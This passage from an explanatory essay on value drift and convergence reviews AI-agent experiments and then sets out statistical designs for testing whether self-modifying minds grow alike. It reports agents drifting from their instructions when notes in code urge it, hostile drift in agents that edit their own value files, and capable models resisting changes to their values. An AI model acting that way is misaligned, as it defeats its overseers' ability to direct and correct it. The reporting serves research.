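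Tallam ran a second experiment with two other models and ten tasks, comparing the wording and meaning of the answers directly instead of asking a model to judge them. After restoration, one model's answers were on average 78 per cent as far in meaning from its original answers as those it gave under the edited description with memories. For the other model, the figure was 80 per cent. This time Tallam had prepared the memories in advance, as 50 short notes about software that were unrelated to the edited values. One model's answers shrank from an average of 1,580 characters at first to 575 after restoration, perhaps because it imitated the short notes.

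Tallam acknowledges that this experiment can't distinguish a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of adding any extra text. Doing so would have required agents with restored descriptions and cleared memories. The first experiment still illustrates how restoring one part of a mind may not restore behaviour that another part now supports. An emulation that went back to a complete saved copy, as Hanson imagines, would avoid this problem but lose everything it had learned since the copy was made.

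### Whether agents on Moltbook become alike

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote in topic-based forums while people watch. Researchers can use it to study whether agents with different instructions grow more similar when they interact, but they disagree about the answer.

Some evidence suggests that agents stay as their owners configured them. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran 13 agents on the site for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four of them differed only in the personality described in SOUL.md. The one told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and the one told to explain things averaged 261. A quarrelsome agent used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as an agent with the default settings.

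The experiment's design partly explains this stability. Wilson and colleagues did not let any of the agents edit SOUL.md, because they wanted to avoid the drift and hostile behaviour reported in agents allowed to edit it. The prompt that started each session also reminded these four agents to follow their personality. Length and tone are matters of style, so two agents could sound completely different while having the same goals.

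*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied the site as a whole in its first weeks. The average content of posts soon stabilized, but individual agents remained diverse and adapted very little to those they talked to, so the stable average was not a sign of agreement.

Other studies found more change. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. After receiving many upvotes, agents posted more, and their posts drifted from their declared personas. Agents also adopted the customs of particular forums and objected when others broke them. Such imitation would make agents within a forum more alike, but it could increase the differences between forums with different customs.

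*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) compared agents with Reddit users and found that the agents' writing covered a much smaller range of meaning at every age. Each agent's range also narrowed over time, and there was a weaker trend of agents becoming more similar to their contemporaries. Agents can each narrow their range without becoming more alike. For example, an agent that writes only about chess and another that writes only about grief both have a narrow range but have little in common.

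These findings may be compatible. An agent may hardly respond to the individual agents it talks to, yet still drift along with the rest of the site because the agents there all run on a few similar models. The studies also covered different periods and used different measures. None measured terminal values.

It isn't clear that most of the agents have stable preferences. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tried to predict which forums agents would join next, using ten weeks of data on about 175,000 agents. The agents' descriptions of themselves did not improve the predictions, and recommending popular forums worked better than some methods that try to learn each user's tastes. On human platforms, predictions usually get worse as the data age, because people's interests change. The predictions for agents did not, which could mean that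 the agents had stable interests or that they had none. But the active agents had joined only about two forums each on average, so any method had little to learn from, and Li and colleagues could see only the agents' public descriptions, not their SOUL.md files, which stay on the owners' machines.

An apparent change in an agent's values on Moltbook could be a change in what its owner wanted, because owners write the agents' files and can change them at any time. Some posts may also come from people posing as agents. For her case studies, Lewis chose three agents whose records ruled out a human controlling them.

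### Drift away from instructions

Agents can also change their behaviour when nobody edits their files. Researchers use the term goal drift when an agent gradually stops following the goal in its instructions. Goal drift differs from value drift, since an agent may break an instruction because it conflicts with values the agent acquired in training.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tested three models on programming tasks in which privacy or security conflicted with usefulness, convenience or speed. Notes in the code urged each agent to break its instructions. The agents usually drifted further from their instructions as they worked through more tasks. Two of the models abandoned instructions that put usefulness ahead of privacy but kept to those that protected privacy, while the third did the reverse.

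The same kind of pressure moved agents in opposite directions, depending on what they already seemed to value. Agents that started with identical instructions could end up behaving very differently, even though their underlying values had not changed. Power had a similar effect on people in the experiments on moral identity. The evidence is limited because the tasks were small, every choice had only two options, and one side of each conflict always concerned safety.

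### Whether larger models have more similar preferences

Language models might show whether more capable minds tend toward the same values, because developers train them at many levels of ability. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. They then calculated the scores for these outcomes that best fitted each model's choices. More capable models chose more consistently, and their scores were more alike. These models were also more opposed to having their values changed later, as Omohundro's argument would predict.

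The rise in similarity may partly reflect the rise in consistency. Suppose two models have the same preferences, but half of the variation in each one's measured scores is random error. The correlation between their scores would be about 0.5. If better models reduced the error to a tenth of the variation, the correlation would rise to about 0.9, even though the preferences had not changed. To show that the models' preferences are converging, researchers would have to correct for how consistently each model answers.

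Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raised a related doubt in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that models' stated preferences can shift with small changes in how a question is presented. Forcing a model to choose between two options can also create an apparent preference when the model would have chosen a neutral answer if offered one. This criticism applies most strongly to claims about particular preferences, such as how a model ranks lives in different countries. It applies less to claims about a broad pattern across many models, unless question format affects large and small models differently.

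Even if the pattern is real, greater ability may not be the cause. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models grow alike because their training text overlaps. Many developers also train their models to be helpful and harmless in similar ways. Models with such similar training could agree more as they become more capable, but this would not show that any intelligent agent would reach the same values. A better comparison would use models trained on separate bodies of text from cultures with different values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift* reviews earlier research in which leading models seem to share core values but differ in their ethical profiles and apply the shared values inconsistently.

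### From agents to people

AI agents allow experiments that would be impossible with people. A researcher can start ten identical copies of an agent, change one sentence in their values, watch what they do and then restore them to their original state. The same methods might one day help researchers study brain emulations.

The results are harder to apply to people. In Liang's experiment, the six groups used the same model and differed only in a short text, while human groups differ in upbringing, memories and loyalties. Agents like these probably converge more easily than people would, because their differences are shallow. They may also be easier to push apart, since one new sentence can change how an agent behaves, and few adults would change as much after reading a sentence that told them what to value.

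Language models also learn from human writing, so an agent that becomes wary after reading about attacks, or takes up the customs of a forum, may be reproducing how people describe such situations. If so, its behaviour is weak evidence that a different kind of mind would respond the same way, and it can't independently confirm what psychologists have found in people.

The experiments are more useful for suggesting questions to ask about people. For example, Liu's most cautious agents were the least willing to edit themselves, but none of the enhancement surveys asked people both how much they value security and whether they would accept a change to their values. Americans who cared more about sanctity were less willing to accept enhancement, which suggests that some values do make people reluctant to change themselves, and that this helps those values last.

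## How the question could be tested better

Liang and colleagues gave some AI agents, but not others, the power to edit their own values. No one seems to have done the same with people. A weak version of the experiment is already possible, because people can take some drugs safely, choose whom they talk to and decide which influences to keep.

### What a sound test needs

Researchers would measure all participants' values, give a random half some means of changing their own values, and then measure everyone again. The people given the means should decide for themselves whether and how to use it. If the researchers chose the change, they would learn the effects of a particular drug or discussion, but not how people would choose to change themselves.

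The other half matters because people's scores can spread out or bunch together for unrelated reasons. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis of Differences* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a trial of online therapy for depression. Among patients offered the therapy, the standard deviation of depression scores, which measures how far people typically lie from the average, rose from 8.3 at the start to 11.2 four months later. Among patients on the waiting list, it rose from 9.3 to 13.5. The therapy may therefore have kept patients closer together than they would otherwise have been, though the evidence for this was weak, with a p-value just above 0.05. Without the waiting list for comparison, the therapy would have appeared to make patients less alike.

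Participants should come from several groups with different starting values, and the researchers should commit in advance to measuring each group's average and spread. A single figure for overall spread can stay the same even when the distance between the groups' averages and the spread inside each group both change. For two groups of equal size, the overall variance (the standard deviation squared) is the variance inside the groups plus a quarter of the squared distance between their averages. If the averages are 4 points apart and the variance inside each group is 1, the overall variance is 1 + 4 = 5. If the averages then move to 2 points apart while the variance inside each group rises to 4, the overall variance is 4 + 1 = 5 again.

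### Regression to the mean

When researchers measure people's values twice, those with the highest scores on the first test tend to score lower on the second, even if their values haven't changed. Every score contains some error from mood, tiredness or a misread question. Many of the highest scorers had errors that raised their scores the first time, and they are unlikely to have errors as favorable again. Francis Galton found a similar pattern in height more than a century ago, when he observed that tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves and short parents tend to have taller ones.

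Suppose a population averages 5 on a ten-point scale, and researchers choose one group because its members average 8 and another because its members average 2. They then test everyone again. If the correlation between the two tests is 0.8 and the population's average and spread stay the same, each group's expected distance from 5 on the second test is 0.8 times what it was on the first. The groups' expected averages are now 7.4 and 2.6, so the gap falls from 6 points to 4.8 although nobody's values have changed. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* points out that this is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group.

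Economists have made this mistake more than once. Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, recalls that the statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed Horace Secrist's book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* in 1933, chiefly to warn readers not to conclude that firms tend to become mediocre. Quah (1993), in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, criticised economists who saw that initially richer economies grew more slowly and inferred that incomes were converging. He showed that this pattern is compatible with an unchanged spread of incomes, and his more direct measurements suggested that incomes were diverging.

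The spread can grow even while the extremes move inward. In an example from *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, parents and children both average 68.2 inches in height, with a correlation of 0.5, but the children's heights vary more, with a standard deviation of 2.8 inches compared with 2 for the parents. Even so, a parent who is 2 inches above average can expect a child only 1.4 inches above average.

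A randomly assigned comparison group solves the problem of regression to the mean, because it regresses just as much and researchers can subtract its apparent convergence from the other group's. They can also test everyone twice beforehand, using the first score to sort people into groups and the second as the starting point. In Liang's experiment, the highest- and lowest-scoring sets of agents moved toward the middle. The researchers could easily run those two sets again with fixed values and compare the self-editing agents with the new runs.

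### When a changed mind reads the question differently

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers, whichever group they belong to and whenever they answer. Modifying someone's mind could break this. Suppose a woman rates her kindness at 8, then takes a drug that makes her notice needs she used to overlook. She now helps people more but rates herself at 6, because she expects more of a kind person.

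In a simple model, each answer equals a + bv plus some error, where v is the strength of the value, b is how strongly the answer responds to it, and a is a constant that shifts every answer equally. If a is 0 and b is 1, two people with values of 2 and 8 give answers 6 points apart. If a drug makes both avoid strong language, so that b falls to 0.5, their answers are only 3 points apart and they seem to have converged. If one group takes a drug that raises its a by 2 and the other does not, the measured gap between the groups changes by 2 points without any change in values.

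Researchers can address this by having people rate the same fictional characters before and after the change. Suppose the woman rated a neighbour who visits a sick friend every week at 6 before the drug and 3 after it. Her standards have risen, and she now rates herself 3 points above the neighbour instead of 2. Researchers can also ask several questions about each value and check whether the answers are still related in the same way. Comparing spreads requires b to stay the same, and comparing averages requires both a and b to stay the same. Choices with real costs, such as dividing money with a stranger, are a further check that doesn't depend on how people describe themselves.

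The ends of a scale can also create false convergence. If a drug makes everyone more compassionate, many people will score the maximum of 10, even if they still differ. Mills and colleagues think a similar effect at the bottom of the depression scale may explain part of the smaller spread among treated patients. Amounts of money have no upper limit, but their spread often grows with their average, so researchers may want to divide the standard deviation by the average. Dividing this way makes sense only for a scale with a true zero, such as money or cholesterol. Across 22 statin trials, cholesterol varied less among treated patients than untreated patients in absolute terms but, if anything, slightly more relative to the average, which was lower in treated patients. Researchers studying values should therefore say beforehand whether they mean absolute or relative gaps.

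### Who chooses to change

Selective adoption means that people who choose to change themselves already differ from those who don't. Suppose half a town takes an empathy drug, and a later survey finds that users average 7 for compassion and non-users 5. The drug may have added 2 points, or it may have done nothing and appealed to people who were already compassionate.

Researchers could recruit people who want the drug, give it to a random half of them now, and let the others have it when the study ends. This would show only what the drug does to volunteers. To learn how it would affect a whole population, researchers could offer it to people chosen at random and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they took the drug. If the offer raises use from 10 to 60 per cent and average compassion by 1 point, people who took the drug because of it became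 more compassionate by an average of about 1/0.5 = 2 points, provided that the offer affects compassion only through the drug. The same comparison would show how the spread of compassion in the population changes when people decide for themselves whether to take the drug.

Selection bias can return if people drop out. Only 210 of the 297 patients in the therapy trial gave scores at four months. Mills and colleagues therefore checked the starting scores of those who remained and found no difference in spread between the two arms. Strict entry rules can also distort the result. Howes and Chapman (2024) warn in *Understanding variability* that excluding some kinds of patient can make a treated group look artificially uniform. A study that turned away people with extreme views would have the same problem.

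### How many people a study would need

The usual approximation for comparing two spreads works with the natural logarithm of the standard deviation. If a study has n people per arm, the estimated logarithm in each arm has a variance of about 1/(2(n − 1)), so the difference between the arms has a variance of about 1/(n − 1). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, that difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times its standard error, which is 1/√(n − 1). If R is the larger standard deviation divided by the smaller, then ln R = 2.80/√(n − 1), and therefore

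n = 1 + (2.80/ln R)²

If the standard deviation halves, R is 2 and ln R is 0.693. Dividing 2.80 by 0.693 gives 4.04, squaring that gives 16.3, and adding 1 gives 17.3, so each arm needs 18 people. If the standard deviation falls by 10 per cent, R is 1/0.9 and ln R is 0.105. The same steps give 26.6 and then 706, so each arm needs about 700 people.

| Fall in standard deviation | People needed per arm |
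|---|---|
| 50% | 18 |
| 25% | 96 |
| 10% | about 700 |
| 6% | about 2,000 |

For a fall of 25 per cent, the exact calculation in *power twovariances*, a page of the manual for the statistical software Stata, gives 97. Both methods assume that scores are normally distributed. Answers about values often cluster at the ends of a scale, so researchers may need a larger sample and a test that is less affected by this, such as Levene's.

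Medical trials suggest that most changes in spread are small. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* compared the arms of 208 trials and estimated that treatment lowered the variance by about 11 per cent on average, or the standard deviation by roughly 6 per cent. Three of its six reviewers did not approve the paper, but Raittio, Leite and colleagues (2024) say in *Do all individuals benefit equally from non‐surgical periodontal therapy?* that earlier analyses also found modest changes, of up to about 20 per cent in either direction. Direct editing of values might change spread far more than medicines do.

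A trial needs more people to detect a change in the gap between two groups than to detect an equal shift in everyone's average. If the standard deviation inside each group is 2 points, detecting a 1-point shift in everyone's average takes about 63 people per arm, or 126 in all. Detecting a 1-point fall in the gap takes about 126 people from each group in each arm, or 504 in all. This agrees with a rule that Mills and colleagues cite, that showing an effect differs between people takes a trial about four times as large as showing an average effect of the same size.

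### Reanalysing drug trials and following implant patients

The cheapest study would use existing trials. Most published trials report standard deviations, so researchers can often compare the spread of outcomes in the treated and control arms without the original data. But a trial with 30 people per arm, about the size of the trial that compared psilocybin with an antidepressant, can reliably detect a fall in the standard deviation only if it is about 40 per cent or more. Pooling trials makes smaller differences detectable. When Mills and colleagues combined 11 trials of computer-based therapy, the variance was about 18 per cent lower in the treated arms, though the confidence interval just included no difference.

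Few drug trials measure participants' values, which limits what pooling can achieve. To find out whether opposed groups converged, researchers would also need each participant's answers from before and after treatment. These methods are designed for trials with different people in each arm, so they would not suit experiments like Crockett's in 2010, in which every volunteer took both the drug and the placebo.

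Medical researchers mostly compare the spread of outcomes to find out whether a drug works better for some patients than for others. This is harder than judging convergence. Howes and Chapman describe two analyses of the same 17,202 patients in antipsychotic trials that reached opposite conclusions, because the first wrongly assumed that patients who improve more on placebo also gain more from the drug. Convergence depends only on how far apart people end up, which a trial can measure directly.

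Brain implants allow unusually controlled experiments. Raittio and colleagues recommend, where possible, trials in which each person receives both the treatment and the control more than once. Most changes to the mind last too long for this, but doctors can turn a stimulator on and off. With the patient's consent, they could do so in random order and measure the patient's values each time. People waiting for surgery could serve as a comparison group for slower changes. Many patients would be able to tell from their symptoms whether the stimulator was on, and turning it off is unsafe for some. Such a study could show whether stimulation changes what a person wants for its own sake, but its participants would be too few and too ill to show how a society's values would spread.

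### Randomized discussion and mixed groups of agents

To study deliberation, researchers could randomly assign people to mixed groups, like-minded groups, groups they choose themselves, or no discussion. Choosing a group would give people a limited way to change themselves. Since most of the attitude changes in Dallas had faded after ten months, researchers should measure values for several years and let some groups keep meeting. They could also ask participants which of their new opinions they want to keep, then send a random half of the participants regular reminders of their own reasons for those opinions.

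If everyone's answers were independent, an event the size of the one in Dallas could detect a fall in the spread of answers as small as about 10 per cent. Members of the same discussion group influence one another, so the fall would have to be larger than that to be detected.

Researchers could run a fuller experiment with AI agents. They could take models from several developers and start copies of each with opposing value statements. Some agents could edit their statements, some could talk and trade with others, some could do both, and some could do neither. Comparing the four conditions would separate the effects of editing from those of interaction. If agents converged only with others that ran on the same model, shared training would be the likely cause.

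Using several models matters because value statements don't affect them all equally. Liang and colleagues found that agents told to value openness still outscored those told to value conservation on Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model than the one in their main experiment, but not on Haiku, an even weaker model. They did not test whether the agents' revised statements carried over to other tasks. A better experiment would measure values through choices in new situations where no score is at stake, and would word each choice in several ways. Agents that interact are not independent, so 20 communities of 50 agents would count as 20 observations, not 1,000.

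### Asking earlier and later selves

None of these designs would show whether people's values changed in ways they endorse. Whether a change counts as value drift depends on what the person chose or would have endorsed beforehand, so researchers have to ask about this before participants modify their minds. They could record which changes each participant would welcome, which they would reject, and which they would accept only for certain reasons. Afterwards, researchers would ask participants to judge both the change and their earlier selves.

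| Earlier self | Later self | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Endorsed change |
| Approves | Disapproves | A choice the person regrets |
| Disapproves | Approves | Drift, unless the earlier self would have agreed if better informed |
| Disapproves | Disapproves | Drift that both selves would undo |

The selves may disagree because each judges by its own values. The earlier self may also fail to understand what the new life is like, and the later self may misremember the old one. The later self may also approve of the new life only because the change made it approve, as with the drug that makes someone rate any life at 10.

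Randomization provides a partial check, because members of the comparison group started out like the people who changed and can stand in for their earlier selves. Suppose 90 per cent of those who changed approve of the result, and the researchers explain the change and the reasons for it to the comparison group. If 80 per cent of that group also approve, the reasons seem persuasive without the change. If only 20 per cent approve, most of the later selves' approval depends on having changed. That approval might come from an experience that words can't convey or from an edit that produced its own approval, and the researchers can't tell which from this comparison.

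Researchers should also compare selves that are far apart in time, because each Gandhi who takes a pill may approve of the next Gandhi even though the first would be horrified by the last. With people, they would have to rely on old records and the comparison group. With an AI agent, they can restart the saved original, show it the latest value statement without revealing who wrote it, and ask whether it would accept the change. They should ask the same question of a copy of the model with no stated values, since the original's answer may reflect the model's general tendencies more than the values in its file.
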